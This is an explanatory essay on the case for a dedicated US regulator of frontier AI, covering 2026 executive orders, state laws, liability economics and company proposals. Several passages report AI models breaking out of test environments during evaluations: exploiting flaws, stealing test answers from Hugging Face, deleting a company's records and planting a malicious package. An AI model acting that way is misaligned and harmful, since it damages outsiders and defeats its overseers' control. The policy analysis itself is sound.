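# A regulator for advanced AI: the case for one, the proposals, and the balance between innovation and public protection

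## What a regulator is and who oversees AI today

A regulator is a public body with legal power to make binding rules for an activity, check that people follow them and punish those who do not. Most countries have regulators for aviation, medicines and nuclear power. Since 2017, technology leaders, scholars and legislators have called for a similar authority over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and these calls increased in 2026 after several companies disclosed that their own models had broken into outside computer systems. The central question in the various proposals is whether a public body should be able to say no to an AI developer.

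In the United States, home to most of the leading developers, no statute gives any agency that job for AI models as such. Even so, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two new models from the developer Anthropic for eighteen days in June 2026. How it did this is a fair guide to what the existing arrangements can do and what they lack.

### Four functions, and some bodies that lack them

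Regulators make rules that bind everyone in an industry. They license firms to carry on an activity, or approve products before they go on sale. They inspect firms, and can demand documents, visit premises or run tests without the firm's consent. They enforce the rules with fines, recalls or orders to stop.

Few regulators do all of this in equal measure. The US car-safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, runs cars into walls with dummies inside, publishes the results and sets national standards, as the Associated Press recounts in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of getting the agency's approval before sale, but the agency can order a recall if a certification is wrong. It is still a regulator, because manufacturers must follow its rules.

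A body that cannot compel companies to act may still be useful, but it is not a regulator. A standards body, for example, writes down good practice and leaves others to adopt it. In October 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published ten practices, none of them legally binding, for companies that train or test AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) lists some of the advice: strict limits on network access, ways to shut an agent down quickly, and controls designed on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings.

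A testing institute measures what a model can do and reports the result, but it may have no legal power to keep a model off the market, even one it finds dangerous. A voluntary accord is a promise that a company can break at the risk of embarrassment. Courts can forbid conduct and award damages, but they act only when somebody brings a case, usually after the harm, and they settle that one dispute rather than supervise the industry.

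### Development, release and use

Rules can apply to a model's development, release or use. Development covers training, internal testing and the company's own use of the model. Release is when outsiders get access. Use covers what those outsiders, such as hospitals, banks or criminals, then do with the model. For a model that is very good at finding security flaws in hospital software, a rule on development could require the company to isolate the computers on which it trains and tests the model. A rule on release could bar the company from releasing the model until its safeguards work. A rule on use could punish anyone who uses the model to break into the hospital's systems, or specify what the hospital must check before giving the model access to patient records.

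The stage at which a law starts to apply matters, because a rule that begins at release does not cover tests that go wrong inside the company. Some of the trouble in 2026 came from such tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

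Laws about development and laws about release and use can also overlap. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, gives the example of chatbot laws. A law governing how a company offers a chatbot to the public concerns release and use, but if it forces the company to change how it trains or designs the model, it is also at least partly a law about development.

### Why frontier models fall between regulators

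Most of the calls concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Because the most capable models keep changing, lawmakers have to define the term by something they can measure. California, New York and Illinois chose computing power: a model counts if its training took more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The federal government chose capability, specifically skill at cyberattack. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, but nobody can measure a capability until there is a model to test.

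Advanced AI is difficult for existing institutions to oversee because it is general-purpose. The same model may write software and summarise a patient's notes. Sectoral regulators have authority over a single field, so they oversee AI only when it is used in that field. The US Food and Drug Administration has a role when a company offers AI as a medical device, and a banking supervisor does when a bank relies on it for lending. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices across the economy, can act when a seller makes false claims about an AI product. None of them regulates the model itself. Skill at hacking or at designing a pathogen doesn't belong to any sector, and a model has it before anyone decides what to use the model for.

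Inspection methods do not carry over easily either. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that no standard process exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even for a task like booking a flight. Older tests check whether the agent booked the right flight but miss serious mistakes it made in the process.

### The testing institutes

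The closest thing the United States has to a specialist AI agency is a small testing centre in the Commerce Department. Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) after President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new wording imposes no duties on companies, as Arnold & Porter point out in *What's In A Name?* (2026). By June 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to let the centre review their models.

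The Associated Press reported in November that the centre receives $10 million a year and has no permanent head. The director who arrived in April lost the job within days, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its safety research, and two former officials said that the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some observers think closeness to the president could bring the centre money and attention. Critics fear that the centre will soften findings the industry dislikes, and the public cannot check for this without published research.

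The British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about eight times the budget but no statutory power over developers. It tests frontier models by agreement with the companies and cannot stop a release. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, supervises general-purpose models under binding law.

### June 2026: a voluntary review and a compulsory block

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a federal review of frontier models before release. Agencies build classified tests for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's signals-intelligence and code-breaking service, decides how well a model must do on them to become a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer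 may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

Every step is optional for developers. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". An earlier draft had given the government up to 90 days, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), and the administration reportedly considered compulsory reviews before dropping them. Trump had put off signing in May because he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026).

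Officials finished the detailed framework by their August deadline, and the White House called in the large AI companies that week to discuss it, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The White House did not publish the framework, and it was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The tests are also classified, so outsiders cannot see the threshold at which a model is covered.

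By then the government had already shown it could act without any of this. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how a researcher at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, in Anthropic's Fable 5, and Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials. On 12 June, ten days after the order had disclaimed any licensing power, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off access for all users, including Americans, but objected that the same jailbreak affected models that had been on sale for months.

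Two weeks later the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Under the terms reported in *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for future releases. After talks with officials, OpenAI temporarily limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*), although the June order had said it was not creating an approval process.

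Export law was poorly suited to the purpose. It governs the movement of goods, software and technical information across borders, but a frontier model usually stays on computers in the United States, and foreign customers use it over the internet. Reddie notes that it is unclear what anyone exports in that arrangement. There was also no public standard for what would count as safe enough, either for Anthropic or for the next developer. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants binding federal rules, calls the June interventions a "de facto" licensing scheme. That description seems right, and it suggests that a state can restrict AI developers even without an AI regulator.

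### The state laws

In the United States, binding rules written for frontier models exist at state level. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, should take effect in January 2027. The Illinois legislature has also passed a bill, SB 315, which still awaited the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared the three measures in June.

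All three require large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure their models against theft and decide on internal use. Developers must also publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. California gives them 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger; New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. Fines run up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in the other two. New York's law also includes a power to make further rules, and the Illinois bill adds outside audits.

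The states make rules and can enforce them, and they have begun to arrange for inspection. California's governor signed two more bills in September 2026 that lay out a framework for independent audits of AI systems. The states do not perform the fourth function, granting permission. Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. If that is correct, a company could comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. In December 2025, an executive order told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court.

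### The September accord and the missing statute

The federal government responded to the summer's incidents with a voluntary pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Five of the executives run their companies: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Sundar Pichai (Google), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (the chipmaker Nvidia). The sixth, Greg Brockman, is OpenAI's president. Days earlier, a Reuters/Ipsos poll had found that 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

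Under the accord, each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep an internal team to check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent board committee should receive the reports and see that managers fix the problems. Large companies handle financial reporting in a similar way, but the law backs financial auditors. The accord contains no penalties or enforcement mechanism, and it leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit observed in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

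Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a committee of about ten people to oversee it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord states that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Even unenforced, it could have some legal effect. Courts judge negligence by the standard of reasonable conduct, and Arnold & Porter note that such commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable, including for companies that never signed.

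On 4 October the president announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its task is to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days. According to the Hindustan Times in *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes considering whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches and hacking incidents. The force can recommend such a requirement, but imposing a general requirement would take legislation.

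No federal statute creates a dedicated AI regulator. Several bills are in circulation, including one that would make the NSA's pre-release review compulsory, but on 4 December the Associated Press found no clear consensus among lawmakers in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Democrats, who want stronger safeguards than the president does, take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027.

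## The case for a dedicated AI regulator, premise by premise

The White House accord of September 2026 left AI companies to police themselves. People who want a regulator instead rarely set out their reasoning in full, but it comes to five claims:

1. Advanced AI can gravely harm people who have no dealings with its developer or its users.
2. Competition and liability law give developers too little reason to prevent that harm.
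3. Existing agencies and courts cannot make up the difference.
4. A dedicated regulator could.
5. It would be worth having even if only one country, or a few, had one.

The argument for a dedicated regulator depends on all five premises. Someone who thinks liability law works well enough can leave the matter to lawsuits, and someone who trusts the existing agencies can support giving them more staff and wider powers instead.

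### Harm to people outside the deal

Customers who buy bad software can complain, sue under the contract or switch to another supplier. A company has no such leverage over the developer of an AI model it never bought, even if that model deletes the company's records. Several companies were in roughly this position in 2026.

In July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype were taking a hacking test, with their usual refusals reduced to measure their full ability. The test computers had no direct internet connection and could only fetch software packages through an intermediary program. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that program, moved through OpenAI's network to a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers.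 They got into its servers using stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws, and took the answers from its live database.

In tests at Anthropic, Claude models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a human configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic describes four resulting incidents. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with a similar name, downloaded its user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

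*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) describes a similar case. Irregular, an outside firm that runs tests for Meta, mistakenly gave the Muse Spark model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's systems. *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo M R, 2026) reported in September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. Google had thought disclosure unnecessary and confirmed the break-ins only after reporters asked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which testers at the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online.

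A sceptic can fairly point out that nobody suffered grave harm in any of these cases. The testers had switched off safeguards that protect the released models. Irregular told Gold that the Meta case involved no sophisticated hacking. Anthropic found that its models never pursued anything beyond the exercise or tried to hide evidence, and it considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. On this view, the companies need better-isolated test computers, which they can buy without a regulator.

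That doesn't explain the OpenAI case, where the models escaped an isolated environment on their own. Anthropic's pre-release audits also did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. When Anthropic rebuilt a misconfigured test as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models in roughly 30%. The company is cautious about how well those rates apply to real systems.

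The incidents show that models can harm outsiders. Grave harm is still only predicted, and Trout (2025) acknowledges in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that experts have reached little consensus on it. Anthropic warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus for a public share offering, according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely such an event is. But even a small chance of harm can justify a regulator if the harm would be large enough.

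### Why lawsuits and competition may not be enough

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, wrote the standard analysis of when to regulate a risky activity and when to leave it to lawsuits. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984), he identified four considerations: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

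Liability usually makes better use of what firms know about their own risks, because a firm that must pay for its accidents will act on that knowledge without any official needing to share it. Liability also tends to cost less to run, since courts are needed only after an accident. Regulation can still be the better choice when a firm could not pay in full for the harm it caused, or would probably escape a lawsuit, because the firm then has too little reason to be careful.

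Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the argument into mathematics. Suppose a firm spends an amount x on precautions, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident would do harm h. The best level of spending for society is the x that minimises the cost of precautions plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

The firm has assets y, and if an accident happens there is a probability q that someone sues. The firm cannot lose more than it has, so it minimises something smaller:

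x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm, h, and the firm's assets, y. If q is below 1, or the assets are smaller than the harm, the firm spends less on precautions than society would want.

If a firm worth $50 billion has a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion. A $200 million precaution that halves the chance would prevent $500 million of expected harm and leave society $300 million better off. But the firm can lose at most $50 billion, so halving the chance is worth only $25 million to its owners. If liability is its only reason to take care, it will not spend $200 million to save $25 million, even if it understands the risk perfectly and is certain to be sued.

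The result changes with the firm's assets and the chance of a lawsuit:

| Firm's assets | Chance that someone sues and wins | Value of the precaution to the firm | Worth $200 million to the firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 100% | $25 million | No |
| $50 billion | 50% | $12.5 million | No |
| $400 billion | 100% | $200 million | Breaks even |
| $1 trillion or more | 100% | $500 million | Yes |
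| $1 trillion or more | 40% | $200 million | Breaks even |
| $1 trillion or more | 20% | $100 million | No |

The figure of $50 billion is too low for some of today's developers. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, and Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If a court were certain to hold a $2 trillion firm responsible, the firm would take the precaution without a regulator. This weakens the usual version of the argument, which assumes that developers could not pay.

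One reply is that a valuation largely reflects expected future profits, so a company that had just caused a trillion dollars of damage would be worth much less by the time the victims collected. Another is Trout's point that the assets of AI start-ups are mostly ideas and staff, which creditors often cannot recover when a company fails.

The other reply is that the developer may not be sued. In the example, even a firm that can pay in full must face at least a 40% chance of having to do so for liability to work. Shavell expected lawsuits to be unlikely where the harm is hard to trace to its source or is spread thinly over many people. A cyberattack carried out with a model could fit both descriptions, and victims who never learn which model was used cannot sue its developer. *Certified Safe*, a 2024 proposal for approving frontier models before release, argues that the possible harms of AI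 are too unpredictable for liability to make developers take full account of them.

Developers' voluntary safety commitments can still count against them in court, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) concludes that many developers may already be open to negligence claims. This should make lawsuits more likely to succeed, but nobody will know how much more likely until victims bring cases. A lawsuit would also come too late to help with the very worst harms.

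Competition can also make firms careful, but mainly where customers bear the harm. Trout sees little sign that developers neglect the frequent, small failures of their products. Developers have poor incentives to prevent catastrophes that fall on outsiders. They are racing for market share, and safety research costs money upfront and benefits rivals who did not pay for it. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped safety promises of their own in the past two years. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade and could not cancel about 80% of it, so any pause would be very expensive.

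The claim that developers have too little reason for care therefore holds for rare, enormous harms to outsiders, and much less well for ordinary faulty products. Even where it holds, in Shavell's model it is generally best to use regulation alongside lawsuits, not in place of them. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would need if it acted alone, and liability pushes the riskier firms above it. Regulation has to provide all the incentive for care only when the threat of a lawsuit is very weak.

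### Whether existing bodies could fill the gap

There is a respectable case for leaving AI to the sectoral regulators. Much of the risk depends on what people use a model for, and a medicines agency, for example, already understands drug errors and has the legal powers to act on them. A new body would have to learn or duplicate all this. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a proposal by Verma, Salha and other student fellows at Dartmouth College, points out that older laws against discrimination in hiring, lending and housing also apply when a machine makes the decision. It describes the American system as flexible but badly coordinated.

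The 2026 incidents are a problem for this position because the models caused damage during tests, when no hospital or bank was using them, so sectoral regulators had no role to play. Verma and colleagues propose a new federal agency that would certify AI systems for deployment but would not regulate their development, so it would have missed these incidents too.

Officials took limited action. A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*. The White House told the companies that its voluntary testing scheme would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The attorneys general may still bring a case, but it would deal with a break-in that has already happened.

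State laws go further, but Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, doubts they can go far enough. Illinois would require audits without clearly giving any state agency the power to write detailed rules for them. Companies would pay their own auditors, and Bullock expects the auditors to compete by being lenient. Bullock also says xAI satisfies California's law with a cursory document. Bullock criticizes the June 2026 export controls because the government was caught by surprise and improvised, without giving the company due process.

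Another option is to make developers buy insurance. An insurer that must pay for accidents has reason to inspect developers, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse to cover the most dangerous firms. Existing policies leave out most catastrophic AI risks, since they almost always exclude events like war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, proposes compulsory cover for catastrophes, ideally from a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own.

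The size of the insurance market limits what insurance can do. Trout estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of cover. In the worked example, halving the risk would make a $20 billion policy about $10 million cheaper. The precaution is worth another $25 million to the firm because it protects the firm's own assets, but the total of about $35 million is still far below the $200 million cost. The insurer could demand the precaution as a condition of cover, but it would be protecting only its own $20 billion. Developers would also have to be forced to buy the policy, which requires a law and somebody to enforce it.

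In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They emphasise what they call societal resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence. A hospital with up-to-date software and good backups is safer from every model, including foreign and open-weight models that an American regulator could not recall.

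The Hugging Face case offers some support for relying on resilience. The company's security staff and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intruders, and had begun containing the damage by the time OpenAI contacted it. The owners of the fifteen systems that installed Mythos 5's malicious package did less well. Resilience depends on a very large number of organisations, many of them short of money and staff. A regulator that could make developers report incidents would help these organisations learn what to prepare for. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also urge institutional reform, so their argument is more about priorities than against regulators.

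Existing regulators can probably deal with most harms from AI used in fields they already oversee. They have little ability to oversee what happens inside an AI developer, and giving them that ability would take new legislation and new staff, which is most of what a dedicated regulator would need anyway.

### Whether a new agency could do better

On 11 September 2026 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, called for a five-member AI commission in *The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein 2026). It would be able to investigate companies, demand regular reports, write rules, impose civil penalties, and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein is unsure about licensing. He thinks the commission should be independent of the president but doubts that Congress has the constitutional power to make it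 so. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has also called for an independent agency.

Supporters often compare AI with older industries. Rao (2026) reports in *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* that one of the scientists known as the godfathers of AI wrote that governments should approach it like medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. The comparison shows that governments can build expert agencies for difficult technologies, but not that they can do so as fast as AI is changing.

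Bullock, by contrast, sees the speed as a reason for the federal government to start building expertise before it knows exactly what it will need. In Bullock's view, if AI creates serious national security problems within the next ten years, and possibly within two, the government will have to act, and it cannot assemble the necessary expertise in days or months. The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would authorise $100 million a year for the federal testing centre and let it make rules for audits. Bullock considers the draft the best federal framework so far but opposes passing it as written because it would override too many state laws.

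The main obstacle to effective regulation is the regulator's lack of information. In Shavell's model, the regulator does not know each firm's circumstances, so it sets one standard for all, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. This problem looks severe for frontier AI. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes that developers have more information than anyone else and get it earlier, and that some of what they know may be difficult to convey even if the law requires them to share it.

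Still, the model assumes that the regulator oversees many firms and cannot tell them apart. Only a few companies develop frontier AI, and an agency with inspectors could get to know each of them. Officials may also have information that the companies don't, such as intelligence about foreign hackers. In an extension of the model, Shavell shows that a regulator with information that firms lack can correct for their underestimating a danger.

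A related objection is that rules written before anyone understands the risks will fail to address them. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described this dilemma. While a technology is new, nobody knows enough to control it well, and by the time they do, it is too entrenched to change easily. Trout calls AI a classic case of the dilemma.

Anthropic's experience shows how this could happen. Before the incidents, the company had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and that couldn't be solved within the permitted limits. If a regulator had written the best testing practice of the time into law, the law would have had the same gap. Companies might then have focused on passing the required tests, and the regulator would have needed to make new rules to close the gap.

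This is a strong argument against setting detailed technical rules early. It has much less force against powers to inspect, require incident reports and issue emergency orders, because those are how a regulator finds out what the risks are. Sunstein suggests that the commission might have to report on the dangers within 90 days of being created, which is a sensible place to begin. So a dedicated body could plausibly do better at finding things out and responding to emergencies, but whether it could set better technical standards is unproven. An agency could also delay valuable products or come to serve the companies it oversees, and either failing might cancel the benefit.

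### Whether one country can do it alone

A national regulator would bring some benefits whatever other countries did. If American law had required developers to isolate their test computers properly and provided for inspectors to check, the companies that Claude and Muse Spark broke into would have been safer, even if Chinese developers had no such rule. Most of the leading developers are American, so an American regulator would cover more of them than any other country's could.

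The usual objection is competition with China. If rules slow the more careful developers, a less careful one may be the first to build a dangerous model, and the regulating country will have given up its lead without preventing the danger. How strong this objection is depends on what the rules require. Reporting a break-in is a very small burden for a developer, but waiting months for permission to release a model could be a large one, particularly while rivals release new models every few weeks.

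*Common Dreams* answers that countries solve problems of this kind with agreements and inspections, as Cold War adversaries did with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such agreements can work, but only if both governments are willing. After meeting President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI and agreed only to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. For now, a US regulator would have to work without a Chinese counterpart.

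Developers might also move to a country with weaker rules. A government can reduce the incentive to move by applying its rules to every model sold within its borders, wherever the developer is based, as the European Union does. But a rule on sales would not cover tests that a company had moved abroad, and those tests caused the trouble in 2026.

Control of computer chips might reach further. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that training a frontier model takes enormous data centres and a steady supply of advanced chips. At many steps of the chip supply chain, only one to three companies worldwide can do the work, while each of the nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A government could refuse to let a company accumulate large numbers of chips unless the company accepted oversight.

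Belfield proposes building an international system on the same foundation, starting with national regulators. An international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then align their rules and monitor compliance, and only countries that met its standards could import advanced chips. Belfield expects this to take years or decades. The plan assumes that progress will continue to depend on ever larger amounts of computing power. If developers found ways to train powerful models with far less, or to spread the training over many small sites, the plan would be much less useful.

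Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November 2026 he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

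Belfield's order seems better. Promises of independent checks mean little in a country where nobody has the power to carry them out, and an international agency would have few national rules to monitor. A single country can usefully address accidents and misuse that begin within its borders, and its regulator could later join an international system. But it cannot remove the danger of a race by itself. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact would at least put the two governments that matter most in the same negotiation.

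## What technology leaders have proposed

Many of the most detailed plans for an AI regulator come from the companies it would regulate. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft have each proposed one, and some have since changed their minds about how much power the regulator should have. Critics suspect them of designing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls the latest Anthropic plan "regulatory capture", according to VandeHei and Allen's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

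Technology leaders who want a regulator for advanced AI compare it to the bodies that oversee aircraft, stockbrokers and nuclear material. These comparisons make their plans sound more alike than they are. Some would let a public body stop a model's release, while others would only let it advise against release.

### From Musk in 2017 to Altman in 2025

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, called for an AI regulator in July 2017 at a meeting of US state governors in Rhode Island. He told them that governments usually regulate only after things have gone badly wrong and the public has protested, and that this would be too late for AI. He wanted a public body that would first learn what was happening in the field and then write rules. He did not say which systems it should cover or what it could forbid.

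Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new licensing agency when he testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. The agency would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. It would also enforce safety standards based on tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers and escape. Auditors independent of both the company and the agency would check that models met the standards.

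Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, testified at the same hearing and disagreed. IBM wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI rather than the underlying technology, and Montgomery thought existing agencies could do this. This argument for sectoral regulators was easier to make in 2023, before any model had broken into someone's systems during a test.

Six days later, Altman's company proposed an international version of the idea. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for the most powerful AI. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Companies could start by following its likely rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then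 put them into law. The company also suggested that leading developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. Few people took up this suggestion at the time, but it was a precedent for the calls in 2026 for a slower pace.

In a blueprint published that same week, Microsoft proposed that a new US agency license both the most capable models and the data centres that run them. Developers would notify the government before large training runs, and both their own staff and outside experts would test a model before release.

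Altman's tone had changed by May 2025, when he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a company could release a model would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. By then he was asking for light federal rules. His objection to such approval does not strictly contradict his 2023 licensing plan, because a licence covers a company's activity, and a licensed developer might release many models without asking permission for each. But an agency that can revoke a company's licence has great power over what that company releases.

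Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, moved the other way. Until 2026 his company mainly supported laws that made developers disclose their safety practices, along with export controls on chips. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei attributes this to the Collingridge dilemma, since nobody in 2023 and 2024 understood the dangers well enough to write a good detailed law. He changed his position after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, proved extremely good at finding security flaws in software.

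### Amodei's aviation model

Amodei's essay appeared in June 2026 together with a legislative proposal. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if badly designed or operated, and he proposes a regulator based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). He argues that models should go through technical tests and audits, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail.

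The rules would apply to a model if its training took more than 10^25 operations and its developer either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. These figures come from Anthropic's companion page, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so it would cover more models. The financial test would exempt small companies, however much computing power they use.

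Developers of covered models would have to test them for four kinds of danger:

- help with making biological weapons;
- cyberattacks;
- loss of control, meaning that the model acts in ways its developer cannot stop;
- automated AI research, because it could make the other three worse.

They would publish the results and regular reports on their overall risks, and at least one independent evaluator would publish a review of that work. Amodei leaves open whether the outside testing would fall to a federal agency or to private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He calls the private option a "regulatory markets" approach.

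If the tests revealed an unacceptable risk in one of the four areas, the government could "block or deter" the release. It would deter a release through civil penalties that depend on the company's worldwide revenue and rise with each violation. A fixed fine, such as California's maximum of $1 million, might not deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but a fine that grows with its revenue is more likely to.

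Amodei limits the blocking power to the four dangers and wants protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. An administration that disliked a chatbot's political answers, for example, could not use the power to take it off the market. Anthropic gained a practical reason to care about such protections two days after the plan came out, when the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

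The comparison with aviation is loose. A new airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design, so it stays on the ground if the agency does nothing. Amodei asks for compulsory tests and a power to block releases, which is closer to a veto, so a model might go on sale by default if officials are slow or short of staff. Anthropic also accepts that the government could begin with a lighter approach and add powers as models improve and more evaluators become available. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which compared the executives' plans in July, describes a power to block releases from the first day, but Anthropic's own summary is more flexible.

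Amodei thinks models may eventually be less like aircraft and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. That would justify stricter rules, but he does not want to write them yet.

### OpenAI's evaluator without a veto

OpenAI published *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) on 2 June, eight days before Anthropic's plan. OpenAI's plan builds on the small testing centre in the Commerce Department. Congress would first make the centre permanent and give it more money, faster ways to hire experts and access to classified computers. Once the centre had the skills and staff, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release.

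The centre would test each model as the public would receive it, with its safeguards in place, and recommend improvements. The developer, not the centre, would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the centre's findings along with its own response. The law would set a deadline for the evaluation. If the centre missed it for any reason, the developer could release the model without penalty.

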